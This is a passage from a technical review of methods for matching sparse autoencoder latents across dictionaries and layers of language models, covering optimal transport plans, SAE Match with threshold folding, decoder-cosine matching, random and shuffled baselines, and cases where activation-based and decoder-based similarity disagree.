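Li then replaced the single match with several latents, either a sum of up to eight or a fitted weighted sum of the entire second dictionary. If splitting had caused many of the failures, these replacements should have passed much more often than the single matches. In the setting with the most passes, passes rose only from 1,790 of 2,560 to 1,795 with the small sums and 1,852 with the fitted sums. Among pairs with an encoder or decoder cosine of 0.7 or less, the fitted sums passed for at most 11 pairs in any setting, and each setting had between 544 and 2,048 such pairs. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures here. However, the SAEs in each comparison had the same width, and splitting should be more common when one dictionary is much wider than the other.

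### Dividing a latent among several partners

Optimal transport matches latents without forcing each one to have a single partner. It gives each latent in both dictionaries a weight, then moves the weights of one dictionary onto those of the other in the way that minimizes the total dissimilarity between latents, counted in proportion to the weight moved. A latent's weight can be split among several latents in the other dictionary.

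*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced a version for comparing neurons in networks of different sizes that weights every neuron equally. When the networks are the same size, it reduces to one-to-one matching. Suvorikova and colleagues instead weight SAE latents by their energy, so latents that fire often and strongly count for more. They first scale decoder directions to length 1 so that a latent's activation measures the size of its contribution.

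Write u_j for latent j's share of the first dictionary's total energy, v_k for latent k's share of the second's, and s_jk for their uncentred similarity. The transport plan P is a table of non-negative numbers, where P_jk is the weight moved from j to k. It minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} 2(1-s_{jk})\,P_{jk} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,u v^{\top})$$

subject to the condition that row j adds up to u_j and column k to v_k. The first term is the transport cost. Moving weight between latents with identical activation patterns costs nothing, and moving it between latents that never fire together costs 2 per unit. The second term, the regularisation, penalises plans for departing from one that spreads every latent's weight over all possible partners. It makes the plan unique and easier to compute, but a larger ε also blurs it.

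In the two-by-two example, suppose A1 has 70% of the first dictionary's energy and A2 has 30%, while B1 and B2 each have 50% of the second's. Without regularisation, the optimal plan moves all of A2's weight to B1, along with 20 percentage points of A1's weight, and moves A1's other 50 points to B2. The transported fractions, P_jk divided by u_j, are 100% from A2 to B1, 29% from A1 to B1 and 71% from A1 to B2. The total cost is 0.31.

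For the parent with four equal children, the plan moves 25% of the parent's weight to each child, which accounts for all of it. The transport cost is still 1, half of the maximum, because each child's similarity to the parent is only 0.5. So although a low total cost shows that two dictionaries are similar, a high one doesn't show that anything is missing.

If the parent and its children are the only latents in the comparison, this result is automatic, because the parent's weight can only go to its children. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove a more informative version for whole dictionaries. If every latent splits and no two parents fire on the same token, the unregularised plan moves each parent's weight only to its own children. Real latents don't meet the second condition, because dozens can fire on one token and have the same potential partners.

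Their model of absorption has two latents in each dictionary. In the first dictionary, a general latent might fire on all words that begin with S, and a specific one on the word "short". In the second, the general latent does not fire on "short", and a single absorbing latent supplies both contributions for that word. If "short" accounted for 20% of the energy of the first dictionary's general latent, that latent's similarity would be 0.89 with the second dictionary's general latent and 0.45 with the absorbing one. Hungarian assignment would report two good matches, at 0.89 and 1.00, with little sign of the change. The transport plan moves 80% of the general latent's weight to its remaining counterpart and 20%, the absorbed share, to the absorbing latent.

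This exact agreement holds only as ε approaches zero, and only if the general and specific latents fire in fixed proportion wherever both are active. It also depends on the similarity measure. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case where basing costs on the latents' effects on the output, rather than on their activations, changes the plan, so the fraction no longer equals the absorbed share.

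### What transport found in trained dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues first tried the method on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on simple children's stories. They trained five SAEs with 64 latents each, changing only the random seed, and compared all ten pairs on two sets of 768 story excerpts, one about animals and one about family.

With ε at 0.30, the average transport cost was 1.028 on the animal stories and 1.054 on the family stories. The difference of 0.026 is small, but its 95% interval is 0.023 to 0.030, and the cost was higher on the family stories for all ten pairs of SAEs. The same was true of all 190 pairs when the researchers increased the number of SAEs to 20. The SAEs were the same for both topics, so the difference must come from the text.

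About 64% of the difference came from changes in the energy weights and 36% from changes in which latents fired together. The average similarity was 0.570 on both topics under Hungarian assignment, which counts every latent equally, so the family stories seem to give more weight to latents that the dictionaries represent differently.

The fractions can show that two latents overlap unequally, whereas a one-to-one rule would give only a single match and a single score. For example, latent 21 in one SAE and latent 13 in another both fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family stories, with ε at 0.10, the plan moved 98.75% of latent 21's weight to latent 13. That weight made up only 54.76% of latent 13's total, because latent 13 has about 1.8 times as much energy. Almost all of latent 21 therefore has a counterpart in latent 13, but nearly half of latent 13 corresponds to something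 else.

The topic difference did not carry over consistently to larger models. Across GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents, the difference ranged from −2.3% to +2.1% of the cost on animal stories. In a further test with ten seeds and 3,072 latents, the 95% intervals included zero for all three models. In GPT-2 small with 3,072 latents, the change in weights and the change in joint firing were each about 0.003 but had opposite signs, so they nearly cancelled.

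Energy weighting also concentrates the comparison on very few latents. In the larger models, between 2 and 16 latents held about half of a dictionary's energy, and they often fired on punctuation and common function words. These latents accounted for only 16% to 29% of the transport cost, while the many latents that together held about 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40%. Rare latents therefore match much worse relative to their energy, so for studying rare, specific latents, their individual fractions are probably more useful than the total.

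The biggest practical difficulty is choosing ε. When a dictionary is compared with itself, each latent's weight should stay where it is. In TinyStories-1M, 99.8% of the weight stayed in place at ε = 0.10, but only 69% did at 0.30 and 21% at 0.60. At 0.30, comparing a dictionary with itself gave a cost of about 0.38, more than a third of the 1.03 between different dictionaries. The topic difference in this model barely depended on ε, staying between 0.021 and 0.026 at all six values tested from 0.03 to 0.60.

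The larger models are more sensitive. With ε at 0.10, 73% to 81% of the weight stayed in place in GPT-2 small and TinyStories-33M, but only 28% to 29% did in Pythia-160M. Most of a Pythia-160M dictionary's weight therefore moves to other latents even when the true counterpart is available, which makes its transported fractions hard to read as correspondences. In GPT-2 small at the smaller width, the topic difference was −0.0003 with ε at 0.10 and +0.0084 with ε at 0.60, where its interval excluded zero. Anyone using transported fractions should also report how much weight stays in place when a dictionary is compared with itself.

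### Baselines for match rates

A match rate depends on the similarity measure, the pairing rule, the threshold and which dictionary's size is the denominator. A one-to-one rule could match every latent in a dictionary of 4,096 with one in a dictionary of 131,072, but those matches would cover only 3% of the larger dictionary. It is therefore hard to tell whether a rate is high without knowing what rate the same procedure gives when there is no real correspondence.

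Random dictionaries are the simplest baseline. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve differential equations, matches decoder directions by Hungarian assignment and computes the same average cosine for two dictionaries of random directions. The chance level can vary a lot. A TinyStories-1M dictionary has 64 latents in a 64-dimensional space, where a random direction's best match among 64 others has an expected cosine of just under 0.3. The trained dictionaries averaged 0.435, so a good part of that could arise by chance. For a GPT-2 small dictionary with 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions, the chance level is only about 0.15.

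Random directions are easy to beat, since they share nothing with the model or its data. Karl Li used three controls that keep more of the original setting:

- SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random while their encoders learned. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed the output test.
- SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations. One of 5,120 pairs passed, across the two settings in which Li trained them.
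- Trained SAEs with the matches shuffled among latents. None of 4,608 pairs passed.

Compared with these results, even the lowest pass rate of 12% is clearly above chance. The shuffled control is the most direct check on the pairing because it changes only the pairing, but it shows only that a latent's match is better than an arbitrary latent. The random-decoder SAEs also differ from the trained ones in having more latents active on each input and worse reconstruction.

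Peng and colleagues tested whether dictionaries trained on different texts match merely because the texts are similar. Their baseline was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. These directions should also match more often when the texts are similar, but they matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%, compared with 26% to 59% for the SAEs. This is good evidence that similar texts alone don't explain the SAE matches. But the baseline may be somewhat too easy to beat, because principal components with nearly equal variance can rotate freely among themselves after a small change in the data.

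For activation correlations, one can subtract a baseline from each latent's score before applying a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons with their random mixtures, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same correction and cut-off of 0.5 to follow neurons at three points in training. The correction makes the scores more comparable, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. For SAE latents, shuffling activations within each document would give a stricter baseline than shuffling them across the whole text, because two latents that merely respond to the same topic would keep much of their correlation after the shuffle.

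Comparing an SAE with itself, which exposed the blurring in the transport plans, also shows how high the score can go under the chosen procedure. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this self-comparison as an upper reference for scores between SAEs trained with different seeds.

The right baseline depends on the claim. Comparison with shuffled activations can show that two latents fire together more often than chance, but not that their match reflects something the language model learned. Bricken and colleagues found single-token latents even after shuffling a transformer's weights, and those latents would pass this test too. A claim about what a model has learned therefore also requires the match rate between SAEs trained on models with shuffled weights.

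## Matching by decoder weights

A latent's decoder direction stops changing once its SAE finishes training, so researchers can compare latents from their weights alone, without running any text. The usual score is the decoder cosine:

$$\cos(d_i, e_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot e_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

The score for latent i in one dictionary and latent j in the other is the cosine similarity between their decoder directions, d_i and e_j. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) matches each latent to the one with the highest score and allows several latents to have the same match.

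Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that a high cosine does not show that two latents fire on the same tokens. Direction still carries some information about meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared decoder cosines with the similarity of written explanations for 95,206 pairs of latents. The two were positively correlated in 130 of 136 SAEs, with a median rank correlation of about 0.43. This moderate correlation comes from a check for redundancy within dictionaries, which avoids the complications of comparing layers.

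### Why layers share a space

Most of what one layer adds to the residual stream is still there at the next, so SAEs trained at layers 10 and 11 are likely to learn many of the same directions. The stream's axes are arbitrary, but all layers must share them. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the stream leaves a model's computation unchanged only if the same rotation applies to the embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix. Directions at layers 10 and 11 are therefore vectors in the same space.

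*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took one latent from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and added its decoder direction to the residual stream at earlier layers. This affected the model's behaviour about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. Adjacent layers had counterparts whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity to the latent's, and the similarity tended to fall as the layers got further apart. The evidence comes from only one latent, chosen because it had a strong effect.

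### Growing norms and rotating directions

Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that their length in GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold over that range. They favour the explanation that each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, which makes old content hard to cancel but easy to outweigh with larger new content. In some models, the length shrinks over some layers. Changes in length affect the squared distance between vectors but not decoder cosine similarity.

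Rotation is a more serious problem for decoder cosine. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) measured it with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on all layers at once. Each crosscoder latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for every layer, so the researchers could track how its direction changed without matching latents. In an 18-layer model, most latents' directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. The researchers suggest that MLPs, the feed-forward networks inside each layer, pass on many features without changing their content but write them in a different direction.

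Part of this drift may be common to all latents. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that a fixed linear map of the incoming vector predicts most of what a layer writes, and that a rotation alone accounts for most of that prediction. A common rotation preserves the angles between latents but lowers the cosine between each latent and its counterpart at the next layer.

Matching can still work when the cosine is lower. In the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given latent, so a true counterpart at 0.6 would still be easy to distinguish. Related latents within a dictionary are a greater danger, because a rotation could bring one of them closer to the given latent than its true counterpart.

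The amount of rotation also depends on the concept and the depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed the directions of 17 concepts through 29 models. The directions rotated substantially while the model was assembling a concept and settled only afterward. Decoder cosine should therefore work better for concepts the model has finished assembling than for those it is still assembling.

Correcting for a change of axes shared by all latents may not be enough to match them across layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on all layers, with the same encoder and decoder for each. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, but on a given token many were active at only one layer. Applying the tuned lens, a learned linear map that converts each layer's vectors to the final layer's basis, did not clearly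 increase the number of layers at which latents were active. But the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, not to align latents, so a map trained for alignment might do better.

### SAE Match

The best-known method for matching whole dictionaries by their weights is SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. It looks for a one-to-one pairing π that minimises the total squared distance between paired decoder directions:

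$$\min_\pi \sum_i \|d_i - e_{\pi(i)}\|^2$$

Expanding the square gives:

$$\sum_i \|d_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|e_j\|^2 - 2\sum_i d_i \cdot e_{\pi(i)}$$

Every latent appears in exactly one pair, so the first two sums are the same for every pairing. Minimising the squared distance therefore means maximising the sum of the dot products. This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. If all directions have length 1, each dot product is a decoder cosine, and the method finds the pairing with the highest total cosine.

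The same procedure works for encoder weights. In most of their experiments, Balagansky and colleagues added the encoder and decoder distances together.

### Folding thresholds into the weights

The SAEs in these experiments come from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public suite for Google's Gemma 2 models. They use JumpReLU, so each latent has its own learned threshold θ. Balagansky and colleagues observed that the average threshold and the norm of the residual stream both grow with depth. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar threshold trend for Gemma 2 2B.

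Plain matching does not account for each latent's threshold θ. Parameter folding moves θ into the weights by dividing the latent's encoder row and bias by θ, multiplying its decoder direction by θ, and setting the new threshold to 1.

Suppose a latent has direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 3. If its value before the threshold is 6, it fires and contributes 6 × (1, 0) = (6, 0). Folding divides the value and the threshold by 3 and multiplies the direction by 3. The value is then 2, which is above the new threshold of 1, so the latent still fires and contributes 2 × (3, 0) = (6, 0). If the original value is 2.4, the latent doesn't fire in either version, because 2.4 is below 3 and 0.8 is below 1. The SAE's output is therefore the same for every input.

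The distances between latents do change. Suppose two dictionaries have two latents each:

| Latent | Direction | Threshold | Folded direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| A2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| B1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | (1.8, 2.4) |

The two possible pairings have the following total squared distances:

| Pairing | Before folding | After folding |
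|---|---|---|
| A1–B1, A2–B2 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 5.2 + 5.2 = 10.4 |
| A1–B2, A2–B1 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 7.2 + 0.8 = 8.0 |

Before folding, the method pairs latents with a cosine of 0.8. After folding, it pairs latents with a cosine of only 0.6, because A1 and B2 both have high thresholds. This change improves the matching if a latent's typical strength should count as well as its direction, but makes it worse if only direction should count.

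Balagansky and colleagues introduced folding to account for the growth of the residual stream, but uniform growth cannot change a pairing based on decoders alone. If every threshold in the second dictionary doubled, every dot product would double too, and the same pairing would still have the highest total. Folding can change this pairing only if thresholds differ between latents in the same dictionary. When the pairing also uses encoders, folding changes the relative influence of the two sets of weights. In Gemma 2, it reduced the encoder distances and increased the decoder distances, so the decoder had more influence.

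Folding also makes distance a poor criterion for accepting individual matches. Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.4 apart if both thresholds are 1, but 3.6 apart if both are 3. Balagansky and colleagues found that such differences in scale made the distribution of distances vary between pairs of layers, so a cut-off chosen for one pair may not suit another.

### Results on Gemma 2

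The main tests used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. To check whether matched latents had the same meaning, Balagansky and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the latents' Neuronpedia descriptions and label each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment involved about 1,600 judgements over 100 paths of matched latents. They also measured how often matched latents were active together, using samples of web text, Wikipedia articles and code.

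Almost no pairs were labelled "same" in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. The share of paired activations was also lower in the early layers but did not fall to zero, so some of those matches were probably better than they looked from their descriptions. Written labels are a weak test, as the panic chain showed.

Folding improved both the labels and the share of paired activations. It also lowered the squared distance between folded weights, which Balagansky and colleagues count as further support. That result is nearly guaranteed, because only the folded method minimises this distance.

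A later test by Laptev and colleagues, whose team includes two of the same researchers, found a much smaller benefit from folding. They matched latents between layers 14 and 15, then used the matches to predict the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's latents. Folding helped put the activations on the right scale, but it had almost no effect on which latents were paired unless the matching included the encoder bias. Choosing the match with the highest decoder cosine similarity for each latent gave better predictions than any of the one-to-one pairings, probably because it lets latents share a partner.

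Encoder weights were much less useful than decoder weights. Between layers 19 and 20, matching by the encoder alone gave a low share of paired activations, while matching by the decoder alone did about as well as using both. Balagansky and colleagues left the reason to future work. The reason may be that an encoder row's direction depends more on the rest of the dictionary, because the row has to detect its own latent without responding to overlapping ones.

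Encoder and decoder matches can agree without being good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that both can give a latent the same partner even when the cosine similarities are low, because a partner only has to be part of the best available pairing.

#### Skipping a layer

Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer of the model. They encoded the activations at one layer, passed each latent's activation to its match in the next layer's dictionary, and decoded the result with that dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this increased the model's prediction error only slightly.

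That is good evidence that the matched directions are nearly interchangeable, because arbitrary pairs would have added unrelated directions. But skipping the layer and decoding with the earlier layer's own dictionary, which requires no matching, worked at least as well. The test therefore shows mainly that neighbouring layers are similar, not that the matches capture what the skipped layer would have changed.

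#### The effect of sparsity

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to differences in sparsity. The dictionaries for layers 2, 3 and 4 average 141, 59 and 125 active latents per token, which means that many of the latents active at one layer cannot have an active partner at the next. When they chose dictionaries with more similar sparsity, the matches predicted the next layer's activations significantly better.

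This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the averages stay between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10, yet hardly any pairs were labelled "same" before layer 10. The early layers may also change directions more. *Through the Looking Glass* found that the first layer's changes to the stream, excluding rotation, are three to five times as large as any later layer's. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites measurements in which rotation dominates the early layers and becomes less important in the late ones.

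Match quality also depends on how sparse the dictionaries are. Across five pairs of dictionaries for layers 20 and 21, the matches predicted the later layer best at about 70 active latents per token. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that sparser dictionaries reconstruct the activations too poorly, while those with more than 100 active latents include noisy latents that are hard to match. The increase in prediction error, however, kept falling as more latents were active, so the best sparsity depends on the measure. The figure of 70 also comes from a single pair of layers.

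### Matches over several layers

To match latents at layers 10 and 15, one can compare the two dictionaries directly or follow the matches from 10 to 11, 11 to 12 and so on. Following the chain means composing the pairings:

$$\pi_{10\to15}(i) = \pi_{14\to15}(\pi_{13\to14}(\cdots\pi_{10\to11}(i)))$$

A chain of matches between adjacent layers can follow a direction that rotates gradually. If each layer turned a direction by 20 degrees in the same plane, the cosine between adjacent layers would be 0.94, but after four layers the cosine with the starting direction would be only 0.17. Comparing the first and last layers directly might miss the match.

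The disadvantage is that errors accumulate. If each step were correct for 90% of latents, and a path never recovered from an error, only 59% of paths would still be correct after five steps and 35% after ten. A path that has switched to the wrong latent can still look convincing, because every later match may be good.

Balagansky and colleagues tested direct and composed matching from layers 10, 12 and 20, again using a language model to compare descriptions. With direct matching, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Composed matches were adequate between nearby layers, especially late in the model, but diverged from the direct matches over longer distances. At these depths, accumulated errors seem to have harmed the matches more than the rotation of directions did. Laptev and colleagues nevertheless build their flow graphs by composing short-range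 cosine matches, because they consider direct matching over long distances difficult.

### When decoder matching is practical

The main advantage of decoder matching is that it needs no text, so the choice of dataset cannot affect the result. Comparing two dictionaries of 16,384 latents takes about 268 million dot products, which a GPU can compute in a single matrix multiplication. The one-to-one assignment takes longer, but it can be avoided by matching each latent to the one with the highest cosine similarity.

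Rare latents also need no special treatment, because even a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens has a decoder direction. That direction may be unreliable if the latent rarely fired during the SAE's training. Decoder matching will also assign partners to dead latents, which never fire, so it is worth checking that both latents in a match fire. This check takes far less text than estimating their correlation.

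The method works only if both dictionaries describe vectors in the same space, which is not always the case even within one model. Laptev and colleagues could not use the *Gemma Scope* SAEs for attention because those were trained on 2,048-dimensional vectors, taken before the model maps them to the 2,304-dimensional residual stream. They trained new SAEs on the mapped output instead.

Decoder directions from separately trained models can't be compared directly, even when the models have equal dimensions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared models trained from different random seeds and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. In a tiny transformer with 64 dimensions, reconstructing one model's activations from another's without correction was worse than predicting the average, with an explained variance between −1.53 and −0.58. After a fitted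 rotation, the explained variance rose to between 0.965 and 0.987. Decoder directions could then be compared in principle, but fitting the rotation requires activations from both models on the same text, so the method would no longer work from weights alone.

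## Where activation matching and decoder matching disagree

Activation similarity and decoder cosine often agree, but either can be perfect while the other is zero.

### Two extreme cases

Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small examples in which an SAE reconstructs its input perfectly.

In one example, every activation vector is a multiple z of a single direction g. A "low" latent fires with strength z when z is at most 2, a "high" latent fires with strength z when z is above 2, and both write in direction g. The vector 1.5g activates only the low latent and 3g only the high one, and the SAE reconstructs both vectors exactly. The latents' decoder cosine is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire on the same token.

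In the other example, every activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent has decoder vector g₁, another has g₂, and both always fire with strength z. Their activation similarity is therefore 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

If we match each dictionary with an exact copy of itself, decoder matching cannot distinguish the copy of the low latent from the copy of the high one, because both copies have a cosine of 1 with either original. Activation matching distinguishes these copies but fails on the perpendicular pair, whose latents can be distinguished only by their decoder directions.

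The proof shows what is possible, but training may not produce it. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder whose only input is z could not compute the low latent, because the latent would have to switch off as z increased. Something similar can still happen when another part of the vector indicates context. For example, the idealised children of a split latent share a direction and never fire together. An ordinary encoder could easily compute the perpendicular pair, but training for sparsity favours merging the pair into one latent that writes g₁ + g₂. High activation similarity with a low decoder cosine is more likely between layers, since a layer can pass on a feature in a new direction.

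### From similarity to effect on the output

To see which measure says more about a latent's effect, suppose that a fixed matrix J turns any change in the activations into a change in the model's output. Let a_t and b_t be the two latents' activations on token t, and d and e their decoder directions. Removing the first latent changes the output by −a_t Jd, and removing the second changes it by −b_t Je. The causal similarity is the uncentred similarity of these changes over all tokens. Because J is the same for every token, it comes out of the sums:

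$$s_{\text{causal}} = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t\,(Jd\cdot Je)}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2\,\|Jd\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2\,\|Je\|^2}} = c\cdot\cos(Jd,\,Je)$$

The causal similarity is the uncentred activation similarity, c, multiplied by the cosine after the map. High activation similarity therefore does not guarantee similar effects. For example, if c is 0.9 and the cosine is 0.5, the causal similarity is 0.45. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the causal similarity cannot exceed c in size, so latents with low activation similarity cannot have similar effects.

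The ordinary decoder cosine sets no such limit, because J can change the angle between two directions. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example with directions proportional to u + εv and u − εv, where u and v are perpendicular. With ε = 0.1, the two directions have a cosine of 0.98. If the output doesn't depend on u, only the parts along v matter, and these point in opposite directions, so the causal similarity is −c. J can also map two perpendicular directions to the same output, which makes the causal similarity equal to c.

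The two "pone" latents that Bricken and colleagues found also activate together but have negatively correlated effects on the output. However, they came from separately trained transformers, so each had its own map to the output.

The formula also counts effects as similar only if they occur on the same tokens. For example, the base64 latents for letters and digits have similar effects but mostly fire on different tokens, so their causal similarity would be low even though cos(Jd, Je) could be high. A researcher who wants to know whether two latents do the same thing whenever they fire should look at cos(Jd, Je) separately.

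#### What the constant map leaves out

A constant J leaves out most of what a transformer does after the SAE's layer. Attention depends on the other tokens, MLPs are nonlinear, and normalisation rescales each vector by its own size, so the effect of a given change depends on the input.

When J varies, causal similarity is no longer limited by activation similarity itself, but by a version that gives more weight to tokens where the output is more sensitive to the latents. Suppose two latents each fire at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens and share 100 of them, so their activation similarity is 0.10. If their effects are ten times as large on the shared tokens as elsewhere, the limit rises to 10,000/10,900, or 0.92. Two latents that rarely fire together could thus have very similar effects overall. If they never fire together, their causal similarity is still zero, because on every token at least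 one of them is inactive and removing it has no effect.

The formula also treats each removal as a small step. Suvorikova and colleagues use the function x + Kx³ to show how this can fail. Its slope at x = 0 is 1, so the estimated effect of removing a contribution of 1 is −1, but the actual change is −1 − K. Their bound on the error grows with the latents' squared activations, so the approximation is least trustworthy when latents fire most strongly.

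These similarities are defined for two SAEs at the same point in the model. The same derivation works for SAEs at two different layers if each layer has its own constant map to the output. The second factor is then the cosine between the two decoder directions after each is mapped to the output. The cosine between the unmapped directions does not appear, so it is useful only to the extent that it predicts the cosine between the mapped ones.

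### Stable directions with changing activations

The two matching methods clearly disagree across the training of a single SAE. *Feature Lottery?* trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and saved about 55 checkpoints over 20,000 steps. It matched the latents of different checkpoints by Hungarian assignment, using either decoder cosine or uncentred activation similarity on 50,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

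The decoder cosine between matched latents was between 0.984 and 1.000 for consecutive checkpoints, and 0.895 even between the random starting weights and the finished SAE. But the activation similarity between a TopK SAE's starting and finished latents was only 0.13. As training progressed, similarity to the finished latents stayed flat for about 200 steps, began to rise sharply around step 261, and reached 0.92 by step 1,212 and 1.0 by about step 15,000. In an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty instead, it rose from 0.67 to 1.0.

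The fair comparison is between 0.895 and 0.13, because both cover the whole of training. Consecutive checkpoints would look similar by almost any measure that changes gradually. The higher starting score of 0.67 also overstates the similarity, because about half of that SAE's latents are active on each token, and the uncentred score is high even for unrelated latents that fire that often.

*Feature Lottery?* offers two explanations for the high decoder scores. One is that training resets every decoder direction to length 1 about every 200 steps, so directions move only through the small gradient updates in between. The other is that with many more latents than dimensions, even two random dictionaries would contain nearly perfect matches for each other's decoder directions.

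The second explanation cannot be right. Among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given one has an expected cosine of only about 0.12, and one-to-one matching can only lower the average. The first explanation is partly right, but resetting the length does not by itself stop a direction from changing. The simplest reading is that the directions moved little, even though the tokens on which the latents fired changed almost completely. A cosine of 0.895 corresponds to a turn of about 27 degrees and leaves 80% of a direction's squared length along its random starting direction.

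Decoder matching was accurate about the latents' directions but nearly useless for showing when they acquired their final activation patterns. A high cosine similarity between decoder directions from two checkpoints of the same run may mostly reflect their shared starting point.

### Latents that match a direction but never fire

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether latents with the right decoder direction fire when they should. The test requires knowing the true features, so Bal used a small artificial model. The model compresses 32 input numbers, each zero 95% of the time, into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them. It learned to represent the 22 most important inputs and dropped the other 10.

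Bal trained two SAEs with 128 latents each on the eight-dimensional vectors. One allowed 4 latents to be active at a time and recovered the features well. The other allowed 13 and was a deliberately poor dictionary. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the highest decoder cosine, ignoring sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone in 500 inputs and checked whether its matched latent fired.

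In the good SAE, all 22 features had a match, and two of the matched latents never fired. In the poor SAE, 18 features had a match, and three of the matched latents never fired. The much higher figure of 77% in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run of the poor SAE, in which 17 of the 22 best matches never fired. Most of those 17 cannot have met the 0.90 threshold, because that SAE recovered only about 11% of the features.

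The silent latents were close matches by cosine. The two in the good SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. They were silent because the model had stored some features in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. A latent's activation can't be negative, so it fired for one feature and stayed silent for the other. Latent 78, for example, fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, but it counted as a match for both because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine.

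All five silent latents in the two SAEs arose this way, so keeping the sign of the cosine would have removed them all. SAE Match and the cosine matching of Laptev and colleagues both keep the sign. The audit is therefore weaker evidence against matching between dictionaries than its headline figures suggest. Bal did find one silent latent that opposite directions don't explain, with a cosine of 0.924, in a rerun of the poor SAE on another computer system. It narrowly missed being among the 13 active latents, and tiny rounding differences were enough to change the result.

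For latents that did fire, the decoder direction helped indicate what removing them would do. In the good SAE, removing a matched latent typically changed its own feature's output 134 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. The logarithm of this ratio correlated with decoder cosine at 0.86 in the good SAE but at only 0.47 in the poor one. Decoder cosine may therefore be least reliable for poor dictionaries, which most need checking, although each correlation comes from about 20 latents in a single SAE.

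Bal also switched on the silent latents artificially, with the sign reversed. This raised the output for the missing feature by 143 to 310 times the average change elsewhere. The directions were therefore right and would be useful for steering the model, but a researcher who monitored those latents would never detect the features.

A test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small was much less conclusive. Bal wrote eight prompts with and eight without each of 83 concepts, and estimated each concept's direction from the difference between the average activations. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those latents never fired (14%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 58%). One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Decoder matching that allows reuse would be vulnerable to such latents,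 but here the estimated directions may have shared a component.

### Comparing latents by the model's activations

A third approach to matching latents between layers represents each latent by the activation vectors on which it fires, instead of by its decoder direction. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) take the 500 tokens that activate a latent most strongly and record the model's activation vector at each. They represent the latent by these 500 vectors, each weighted by its token's share of the latent's total activation on those tokens.

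To compare latents from two layers, they take the vectors for both from the same layer. If a latent at layer 5 fires on a word, its point is the layer-6 vector at that word, which can be compared directly with the points of a layer-6 latent. The distance between two latents is the lowest cost of moving one cloud onto the other:

$$D = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,\|x_p-y_q\|$$

Here x_p and y_q are points in the two clouds, and π_pq is the weight moved from one to the other. If one latent has two points with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and the other has a single point, the distance between the latents is 0.75 times the first point's distance to that single point plus 0.25 times the second's. This plan moves weight between activation vectors and is computed separately for each pair of latents, whereas the transport plans of Suvorikova and colleagues move weight between latents. To save time, Cao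 and colleagues compute the plan only for the 25 candidates whose clouds have the nearest centres.

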